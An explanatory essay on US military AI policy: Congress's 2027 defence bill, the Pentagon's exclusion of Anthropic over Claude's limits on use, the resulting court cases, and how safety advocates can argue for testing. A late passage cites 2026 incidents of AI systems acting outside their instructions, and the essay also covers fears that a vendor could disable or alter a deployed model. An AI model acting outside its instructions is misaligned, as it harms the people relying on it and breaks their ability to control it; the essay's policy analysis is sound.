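Congress sometimes cuts funding for a fast-moving programme even while it endorses speed in general. In the month it passed the NSCAI's 19 recommendations, it gave the Air Force only about half of the $302 million requested for the Advanced Battle Management System, a network meant to connect sensors and weapons with help from AI. GAO had reported that the Air Force lacked a firm plan for building the system or a full estimate of its cost.

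For fiscal 2023, Congress refused the Army's request for $400 million to buy up to 6,900 combat goggles based on a Microsoft headset. Many soldiers who tried the goggles in a field test had reported headaches, nausea or eyestrain. Congress instead allowed $40 million to develop a better version. The benefit of testing was easy to see in this case because the soldiers who felt ill could tell legislators what was wrong.

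The Senate's 2027 bill uses a milder method called fencing, which holds something back until officials meet a condition. According to Field, the bill would limit a central Pentagon team that deals with commercial products until the team's guidance and standards improve. Senators don't yet trust the team's judgment, so the bill would slow one of the offices meant to speed up buying.

The industry has also failed to win some of its larger requests by warning about China. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a bill a measure that discouraged states from regulating AI, although its supporters had argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China win. That December, congressional leaders left a similar measure out of the 2026 NDAA. Both bills were almost certain to pass, but governors, state legislators and many Republicans opposed the measure, and testing offices have no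 comparable group of defenders.

The public favours speed less than Congress does. In a spring 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred to develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. The result is harder to dismiss because the Special Competitive Studies Project exists to help America win the technology contest with China.

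However, the question was about AI in general, and someone could want strict rules for chatbots and still want a drone interceptor sent to a base under attack this month. Most respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, which means many wanted both the lead and the rules.

Opinions like these may have little influence on an annual defence bill that few voters follow. In Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*, Sacha Haworth, who campaigns against large technology companies, said the AI industry was "widely disliked" but had "unlimited resources". She exaggerates the resources, but the firms do have lobbyists who read the bill line by line, and most of the 80 percent will never hear that it contained a provision on testing.

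## How do people who raise safety concerns come to be called obstructionists?

People who ask for more testing of military AI, or for limits on what a system may do, can quickly get a reputation for standing in the way, even though hardly anyone in Washington says that the military should leave its AI untested. They get this reputation partly because of the words officials now use to describe delay.

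### The vocabulary of "blockers"

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy used the term "blockers", and in the speech launching it he applied the idea to people as well. He said the Pentagon would treat barriers in areas such as testing and contracting as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University. He also promised a "wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress".

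Some orders in the Department of War strategy make refusing harder than agreeing. An office that denies CDAO's request for data must justify the denial to Michael within seven days. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

Hegseth is right that delay can be an operational risk, but so is fielding a faulty system. Suppose a tester asks for three more months because the drone-video program keeps mistaking tractors for missile launchers. An official could weigh three months of slower analysis against the bad strikes the fault might cause. But an official who has already decided that delay is the danger will see the request itself as harmful, and can refuse it without discussing the fault.

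The word "blocker" also hides what people are objecting to. At least four objections get mixed together:

- **To any military use.** Some people don't want their work, or their company's, to help any armed force.
- **To particular uses.** Others accept most military work but rule out a few applications, such as weapons that choose their own targets.
- **To private vetoes.** Many people think that no company should decide what an elected government's forces may do. Officials usually raise this objection against vendors, but a safety advocate can share it and want Congress to set the limits.
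- **To fielding before testing.** Testers and many engineers have no quarrel with the use and want evidence that the system works.

Good test results can satisfy someone who objects to fielding a system before it is tested, but they are irrelevant to a pacifist's objection. An official who calls a tester's request a "veto" responds to a concern about early fielding by arguing about who should be in charge.

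### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its analysts had far more drone video than they could watch. In March 2018 the technology site Gizmodo reported that Google was helping build software to detect objects in the footage. Google replied that the software only flagged images for people to review and that the work was for "non-offensive uses".

About 4,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which said, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". Google's assurances did not satisfy them, because once the military had the software, it could easily use it for other purposes. They also feared that the public would stop trusting the company. About a dozen employees resigned.

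The Google employees who protested Project Maven were right about where the technology could lead, since the military later used Maven to generate targets in Iran. But their letter objected to any military use of Google's work, so proof that the software was accurate would not have addressed their objection.

In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew its Project Maven contract with the Pentagon when it expired the next year. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms. He said that Google would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The company therefore objected only to particular uses, a narrower objection than its employees'. That October it also stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion,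 partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles.

Robert Work, who had set up Maven as deputy secretary of defence, countered that better analysis of video could save the lives of soldiers and civilians. He also thought Google was inconsistent, because it ran an AI centre in Beijing whose research the Chinese military might use. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. Google denied working with the Chinese military. That July the investor Peter Thiel called Google's conduct "seemingly treasonous". Thiel had co-founded Palantir, which took on Maven work after Google left.

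In little more than a year, a dispute over one contract had turned into a story about American engineers helping China. In 2021, Chaillan was still citing Google's reluctance as a reason the United States was falling behind. Critics had some grounds for calling Google inconsistent, since it had also been developing a censored search engine for China. Their claim that the protest held back the military is weaker, because Google kept working until its contract ended, other firms carried on, and there appears to be no public estimate of how much time Maven lost.

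Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and its Gemini model became the first on GenAI.mil that December.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic was much more willing to work with the military than Google's protesters had been. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The company held a top-secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with CDAO worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

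In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for the right to put it to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. The restrictions had originally filled 25 pages, according to New York Times reporting relayed in ChinaTechNews.com's *US AI arms race* (2026).

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for objecting to autonomous weapons and to surveillance. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. This resembles an objection to fielding a system before testing it, and it could lapse as models improve. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, a worry that better models would strengthen. In both cases, he said Anthropic was relying on its knowledge of how its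 models fail, not second-guessing how the military runs its operations.

The Pentagon held that the government decides which lawful uses to make of a tool it has bought. The best argument for this is that Congress writes the laws and voters can remove a president, but nobody elected Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

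There is also the practical argument that commanders need to know before an operation that their tools will work and that nobody will dispute the terms halfway through. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Having to make such a call during an attack could lead to deaths. The Pentagon also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

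Anthropic could reply that its limits were only contractual. It couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce its terms. The Pentagon had accepted those terms for two years and could buy from another company, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk", treating it as a danger to national security and barring it from military work, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its limits on use.

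Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and wrote that its "selfishness" was putting American lives at risk. Hegseth accused it of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In their posts, neither man discussed whether Claude was reliable enough to run a weapon. The Iran war began the next day, with Claude running inside Maven.

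### What the courts decided

Hegseth made his formal designation in early March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts.

Congress passed the older law in 2010 because it was worried about foreign sabotage of military computer systems, and the law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert one. Judge Rita Lin, in California, blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public and had denied the company a chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a risk.

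Lin drew her evidence largely from the Pentagon's own documents. The whole rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Government lawyers later backed away from this claim, because the company cannot reach a model once the military has installed it. Michael had also written that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin thought nobody who truly feared sabotage would write that. She added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

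The newer law, from 2018, is broader. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit heard Anthropic's challenge to it and refused in April to suspend the designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing, one judge called the model "a fundamental black box" and another called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

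On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by 2 votes to 1, which Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the 2018 law covers "any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function, and that the majority held that motive does not matter. Anthropic may have no off switch, but it shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever. This is the strongest form of the Pentagon's worry about supply, and it applies to every company that trains models for the military.

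The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay of examining how each contractor used Claude. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson replied in dissent that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly and honestly enforces its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

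The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because they apply different laws and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. But they disagree about why Hegseth acted. Lin thought he was punishing the company for what it said, while the D.C. Circuit thought he excluded it for refusing a contract term. Which court was right matters to anyone wondering whether it is safe to criticize the Pentagon in public.

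### The order to contractors

In mid-July, the Air Force told several of the largest defence contractors to remove Anthropic products by 1 September from software used in weapons and control systems. About a month later, the Pentagon told them they did not have to do so immediately, though it might change the guidance again depending on the litigation.

Meanwhile, the National Security Agency kept testing Anthropic's Mythos on American military networks and for use against foreign ones. The New York Times reported that a recently departed senior official compared giving up Mythos entirely to "unilateral disarmament". Banning a leading model causes the kind of delay the Pentagon warns against. The dispute was therefore mostly about control, though Trump described it as a matter of soldiers' lives.

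The Pentagon kept replacing Claude anyway. As of 11 September, it was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Until it does, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

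### A "pattern of conduct"

In June 2026 Trump made it easier to act against other companies by issuing NSPM-11, which directs the defense secretary and intelligence chiefs to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The terminations can be "for default or for convenience", according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The government normally pays for the work done so far when it ends a contract for convenience, but a termination for default can leave the company owing money and with a bad record. NSPM-11 also requires contract terms that stop companies from disabling an AI system or preventing its use.

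Klare sees the dispute with Anthropic as the reason for the clause, but as written, officials could also use it against careless companies. The memorandum's policies include reliable and controllable AI, so a vendor that kept supplying untested models would show a pattern contrary to them. The word "repeatedly" should protect a company that refuses once. But the policies also include removing unnecessary barriers to adoption, so a company that often warned that its models weren't ready might wonder whether officials would count its warnings against it.

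Companies may respond by keeping quiet. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Their silence was some evidence that the concerns were unusual, but future silence will be much weaker evidence, since every vendor has now seen what happened to Anthropic after it spoke up. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

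### When is the charge fair?

Sometimes a safety concern is an obstruction. A reviewer who asks for another test should be able to name the suspected fault, the result that would settle the matter and roughly how long the test will take. If the reviewer can't, or asks for a new test whenever the system passes the last one, an impatient commander has a good case for calling the reviewer an obstructionist.

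The charge of obstruction is also fair against someone who opposes all military AI but asks only for more testing, because no result would satisfy that person. Google's protesters can't be accused of this, since they said openly what they wanted. But they tried to get the company to cancel a military project, so "obstruction" is a reasonable word for part of their aim. Google's own decision was milder, because the company stopped doing the work but left the Pentagon free to hire others.

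A vendor obstructs the military if it keeps the power to interrupt an operation or requires a phone call before troops can use what they have bought. If Michael's account of the December meeting is accurate, the Pentagon was right to reject that arrangement, but it could have done so by refusing the contract. A company is declining a sale, rather than obstructing the military, when it states its limits in advance and offers to help its customer leave.

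Such a refusal would amount to a veto if nobody else could supply anything comparable. Hegseth said he had many other vendors to choose from, and the Pentagon soon brought several onto its classified networks, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic's two limits kept the military from doing anything it was entitled to do.

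## How can safety advocates answer the argument and keep a hearing?

A company that dislikes the Pentagon's terms can refuse to sell, but testers and outside researchers have nothing to withhold, so they have influence only while officials and legislators will listen to them. In most of their answers to the speed argument, they accept that the military should adopt more AI. The exception is when they argue for firm limits or arms control, which would rule out some uses however well the systems work.

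### Testing speeds up adoption

The friendliest answer is the NSCAI's argument that testing helps the military adopt AI faster, because troops abandon tools they distrust. Kane and Chaudhry write that "a commander only fields what has passed a test they trust". The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* calls it a misconception that safety and performance are at odds. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* compares AI to aircraft, arguing that no military would field a fighter jet without flight tests.

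There is some evidence for this. Troops give up on equipment that visibly fails, as some Army units did when they deployed without their Shadow drones. But such cases show only that bad products lose users, not that testing a good product gains it users. There appears to be no study comparing how much troops use the same AI tool with and without test results.

Maven's history complicates this answer. Kane and Chaudhry report that in 2024 evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven has since grown to more than 100,000 users. The software may have improved, and it does much more than identify objects, but people evidently adopted it despite the poor score. An advocate of faster adoption could conclude that troops will take up a useful tool without waiting for testing.

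Troops can also trust a machine too much, a habit researchers call automation bias. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran largely automatically, so their operators had learned to accept the system's output. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns of the same danger in AI meant to help commanders think.

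Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias in a survey experiment that asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, but this levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance on the adviser also depended on whether the researchers described it as highly competent.

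The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so wartime analysts might behave differently. But if a description can change how much people rely on advice, a vendor's brochure might increase use as much as a test report would.

The evidence therefore does not show that testing raises use. Safety advocates can more safely say that troops can learn from testing when to rely on a tool and when not to. They should also admit that an honest test will sometimes reduce the use of a tool that people like.

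### Giving up barriers that protect nobody

Safety advocates can also agree that many rules should go and defend only a short list. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, yet he and Kane want the Pentagon to approve software for its networks much faster. They report that an authorization to operate can take 12 to 18 months. In a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers, nobody reported getting one in under six months.

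A model that changes every few months may be obsolete before officials finish approving it. Kane and Chaudhry would therefore make provisional security approval the default for such models, with continuous monitoring afterwards. They would not relax the separate evaluation of what a system can do, because a model that has never shown its accuracy against human analysts "has no business in a targeting cell".

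For the imaginary program that ranks vehicles in drone video, a short list of requirements might include a test on footage the vendor has never seen, a legal review before any strike, a record of failures and a way to switch the program off. Advocates would be open to negotiating everything else. This approach fits what is known about delay, since most of its causes have little to do with safety review.

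Lawmakers have been willing to combine faster adoption with safety rules. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate committee's version of the 2027 NDAA, includes sections on making security approvals less burdensome and helping offices accept one another's approvals. The same part of the bill contains rules on autonomous weapons.

If safety advocates concede too much, officials may accept the concession and then waive the short list of checks the advocates wanted to keep. A rule that looks useless may also have caught problems. The Army's security check of its new command network found an application with 25 serious flaws, and a provisional approval might have let soldiers use it before anyone checked it. Before giving up a step, advocates should ask what it has caught in the past few years.

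Kane and Chaudhry make another concession that probably helps them. They write that the evidence so far on the school strike in Minab points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases. This means giving up a vivid example of AI failure, but it makes the rest of their case harder to dismiss.

### Asking for capacity instead of delay

Safety advocates can also ask for more testers, test ranges and monitoring, so that the Pentagon can move quickly and still find faults. An official who has promised to remove bottlenecks will find it hard to call that request obstruction.

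The need for testers can be estimated. Suppose each of the eight vendors on the Pentagon's most secret networks releases a new model every three months, for a total of 32 a year. Testers would have two or three evaluations under way at any time if each took 30 days, and eight if each took three months. Congress could use an estimate like this to decide how many testers to fund.

Kane and Chaudhry want Hegseth to make capacity one of his pace-setting projects, with a single leader who controls a budget. The project would cover staff, computing power, data and evaluation, and would have two years to show results. They also want Congress to fund independent testing at universities and federally funded research centres. Testers would compare models with human analysts on classified data, try to fool the models, and repeat the tests for each new version.

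The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* likewise proposes that the Pentagon lead the testing itself instead of relying on vendors. The Pentagon would set common safety thresholds for purchases and keep checking systems after buying them.

Legislators often like such requests. A House Armed Services Committee proposal would create a central register of places to test weapons and new technology, including private and university sites. The committee presented the register as a way to test "more efficiently", a goal that advocates of speed share.

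In the 2026 NDAA, Congress authorized a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate AI and a subcommittee to clarify who is accountable for overseeing it. But by August 2026 all three deadlines had passed and none of them existed, according to Kane and Chaudhry. NSPM-11 had also required reliable AI, but it didn't specify which office should check it or direct money to the work.

New models will keep arriving while the Pentagon hires evaluators. Advocates who ask for more testing capacity therefore also need to propose an interim rule on what troops may do with unevaluated models. Without one, officials can cite the promise of better testing to justify fielding untested systems in the meantime.

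### Sorting systems by the harm they could do

A rule that requires as much scrutiny for a supply chatbot as for a missile invites ridicule. Safety advocates can avoid this by asking for close scrutiny only where a failure could do serious harm. Weighing the harm from waiting against the harm from failure supports the same policy.

Several Democratic senators tried to write such distinctions into law in June 2026. Chris Coons and Jack Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* would sort weapons into two levels of risk. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to human life if it fails, and a Level 2 weapon poses a moderate to high risk. The bill exempts some weapons entirely, including supervised systems that intercept sudden or massed attacks on a base. That exemption would cover the drone interceptor, for which delay is most dangerous.

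The video program shows how hard it is to draw the lines. For AI that is not itself a weapon, Coons and Reed put a tool in Level 2 if it uses legally protected personal data or if its failure would severely affect the mission it serves. A program that mistakes a farmer's tractor for a missile launcher might meet neither test. Under the bill, the secretary must consider civilian harm when sorting systems, but autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems" are exempt. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that this exemption covers the video program.

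Kirsten Gillibrand dealt with this better in her 2026 bill, which includes "intelligence support to lethal targeting" among the uses it defines as "high-consequence". That would cover the program whatever it was called.

Gillibrand's approach also has the advantage of sorting uses rather than products, since staff can use the same chatbot to tidy meeting notes and to summarize intelligence for a strike. But any list gives officials a reason to describe a risky use as harmless, so someone outside the programme has to be able to challenge their description.

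### Arguing openly for limits

Some objections have nothing to do with reliability. An advocate who thinks no machine should ever decide to launch a nuclear weapon should say so and accept that officials will call her an obstructionist, because she does want to block that one use. If she disguises the objection as a request for more testing, officials may come to distrust people who really want tests.

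Fujimoto and Benz, researchers at an American national laboratory, argue openly for arms control on military AI. They point out that rival powers have agreed to limit weapons before, even when compliance was hard to verify. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and inspectors could not tell the two apart from the outside. Experts built a detector that distinguished them by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

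Researchers cannot yet look inside an AI model and agree on what it will do, the way inspectors can agree on a neutron measurement. Private companies also lead AI development, and the technology may change before diplomats finish negotiating. Fujimoto and Benz concede that "the timing for AI arms control may not be now". For the meantime, they suggest confidence-building measures, in which rivals share more about their systems without agreeing to limits.

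Advocates who ask for a firm limit can lose more than their reputations. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for doing so. But polls suggest that many voters would sympathize, and some limits can win over legislators too. In 2023, three Democrats and a Republican congressman, Ken Buck, sought to ban AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee put such a ban in its 2027 bill.

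The committee did not include Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. It may have treated human control of a launch differently because that was already American policy, so writing it into law required the Pentagon to give up very little.

### How the Senate committee wrote its text

The committee's bill combines nearly all of these answers. It draws mainly on the Coons–Reed bill, introduced on 8 June 2026. Reed is the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and Coons is the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the Senate's defence spending bill. The committee finished its draft of the NDAA two days after the Coons–Reed bill was introduced, so the senators had probably settled much of the wording beforehand.

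The committee also took large parts of the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a bill by Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator and former Navy pilot, and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. It would require weapons to let commanders "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Adam Schiff's separate *HALO Act* (2026) would have required accountable individuals for each AI system that recommends or attacks targets.

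Coons and Reed opened with the speed argument's own goal. Under the Coons–Reed bill, Pentagon policy would be to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI "to the extent practicable", with "continuous and rigorous human oversight". Most of what follows is about the oversight:

- Before development and again before fielding, an official would have to verify that people can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force.
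- Operators would need a way to shut down a system that behaves in unintended or illegal ways.
- DOT&E would have to ensure that covered systems work in realistic conditions, whichever purchasing route a programme used.
- Testers would look for unexpected behaviour, check that engineers could correct it quickly, and test again after important changes.

The rule on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) would matter a lot because most fast-track programmes are not on that office's oversight list. The committee also added a repository for failures and near misses and required systems to keep records of how they select targets.

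### Why Republicans accepted it

The Republican majority put this text into the base draft of the bill. There appears to be no detailed public explanation of why, so the reasons have to be inferred from the text and its context.

The text mostly turned existing policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee says in its summary that the bill "codifies in statute" the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons. The next items in the summary include a grant programme for small contractors and a department-wide system for using AI agents "at scale and speed". The committee also approved creating a command for robotic and autonomous systems. A Republican who wanted faster adoption could support the whole package without contradiction.

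Senators of both parties also had a reason to limit what a secretary could change alone, because Trump had ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 only days before the committee finished. Field describes a year of public disagreement between Congress and the Pentagon. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) connects the text to the Anthropic dispute and notes that the committee was trying to regulate the technology for the first time.

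Some Republicans share specific worries about AI. Tom Cotton of Arkansas joined Kelly in a proposal, also in the bill, to study whether AI causes troops to lose essential skills.

The Democrats accepted a weaker text to win this support. The Coons–Reed bill would have the under secretary for research and engineering verify weapons. Michael holds that post, and he also oversees CDAO and the board that waives rules on AI. He would have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before fielding a weapon, but he could waive an updated legal review for a system sent to a real conflict.

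Each verification would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". This is sensible for a missile, but an AI model may have several successors in that time. How well this worked for AI would depend on whether officials counted a new model as a variant and whether DOT&E had enough staff to notice important changes.

The committee approved the NDAA by 18 votes to 9 (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). Kelly voted against the bill, even though it included his provision, because of its cost and what he saw as Trump's defiance of Congress over the Iran war. He had helped write the rules without having to endorse the rest of the bill.

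### What reached the compromise bill

The House Armed Services Committee told the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons and consider many of the same issues, but left more of the details to the Pentagon. The House plan went further in one respect, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. It called for guidelines on AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. The video program plainly does that, even though it may not be a weapon.

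By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, Cooper and Burke (2026) could compare it only with the Senate committee's version. On 22 October the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, published *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, which urged legislators to include strong safeguards in the final law.

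The compromise text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, is dated 8 December 2026. Its part on research and testing has sections on several kinds of capacity:

- a register of test sites and regional test hubs, which the House committee had proposed
- an improved alternative route for testing some programmes, which was in the Senate committee's bill
- deputy directors for DOT&E and the availability of its annual reports
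- places to test small drones and train people to use them

The request for capacity therefore did well, at least on paper. But these sections do not determine what happens to the Senate's rules on human judgment, its incident repository or its nuclear ban, which the committee put in a separate part of its bill. These provisions take effect only if they are in the version that both chambers pass and the president signs. Until then, a secretary can rewrite the policy on autonomous weapons.

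### The case against accommodation

Some critics think safety advocates should not make such bargains. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organizations have taken over decisions about how much risk is acceptable. They say these groups base their tolerance for risk on a supposed arms race and speculative fears about human extinction, when the public should decide democratically.

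Engineers in older fields have established methods for deciding whether a system is safe enough to use. Khlaaf and Myers West think AI developers have replaced these methods with vague terms. They think this "safety revisionism", as they call it, makes it easier to adopt military AI while lowering the standards it must meet.

The Coons–Reed bill gives their criticism some support. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and testing to a "sufficient standard", but sets no maximum error rate. An official could carry out every review it requires and still approve a system that often hits the wrong target. The Pentagon could then accurately say that the weapon had met the legal safety requirements.

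Advocacy groups have also started to talk like supporters of fast adoption. In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, Americans for Responsible Innovation praises the 2026 law's safeguards as "pragmatic and decisive policies" that will help the country "leverage AI for defense". LawAI, which studies AI law, describes provisions that call for a "risk-informed adoption" strategy covering even AI as capable as people. Such wording helps safeguards pass, but it also presents safety as a means to adoption.

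Arguing that testing will help beat China can backfire, because the advocate accepts the race as the standard for judging tests. If a test later slows a programme down, an official can reject it by that standard. Repeating the race story also makes it more familiar to legislators, although nobody has established that China is adopting military AI faster.

Khlaaf and Myers West's criticism is strongest against safety assurances that don't set a standard systems must meet, and weaker against the concern about AI that acts outside its instructions. The break-ins that AI companies disclosed in 2026 show that this concern is no longer just speculation, though they don't show that AI will cause human extinction.

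Refusing to bargain also has a drawback. Without the Democrats' text, the Senate committee might have endorsed faster adoption and added no rules. Safety advocates can reduce the risk of being co-opted by stating, before they support a programme, what result would make them oppose it. They can also defend testing by arguing that it prevents wrongful deaths, which remains true whatever China does.

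### Rewriting an objection

A safety advocate worried about the video program might write to the Army:

> The program makes dangerous mistakes. The Army should delay fielding it until further testing shows that it is safe.

A commander could reasonably ask which mistakes, how much testing, and how anyone would know when to stop. The same advocate could write instead:

> The program mislabels tractors as missile launchers. Analysts make the same mistake with about one tractor in a hundred. Before anyone uses the program to propose strikes, Army testers should run it on footage of 800 different tractors that the vendor has never seen. It passes if it mislabels no more than three. The test will take three weeks. Until it passes, analysts may use it to sort footage but must identify every proposed target themselves. Testers will repeat the test for each new version.

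The figures are invented, but the pass mark follows from them. A program only as good as the analysts would mislabel eight of the 800 tractors on average, and would pass about 4 percent of the time. One that mislabelled one tractor in fifty would have less than one chance in 10,000 of passing. A program much better than the analysts, which mislabelled one tractor in 400, would pass about 86 percent of the time.

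Under the rewritten objection, the headquarters can immediately start using the program for the work that can do the least harm. If a commander needs it for the other work sooner, he can accept that specific risk in writing, so investigators will know who made the decision.

The test also limits the advocate. It covers only tractors, so she has to raise any worry about ambulances before the program passes.
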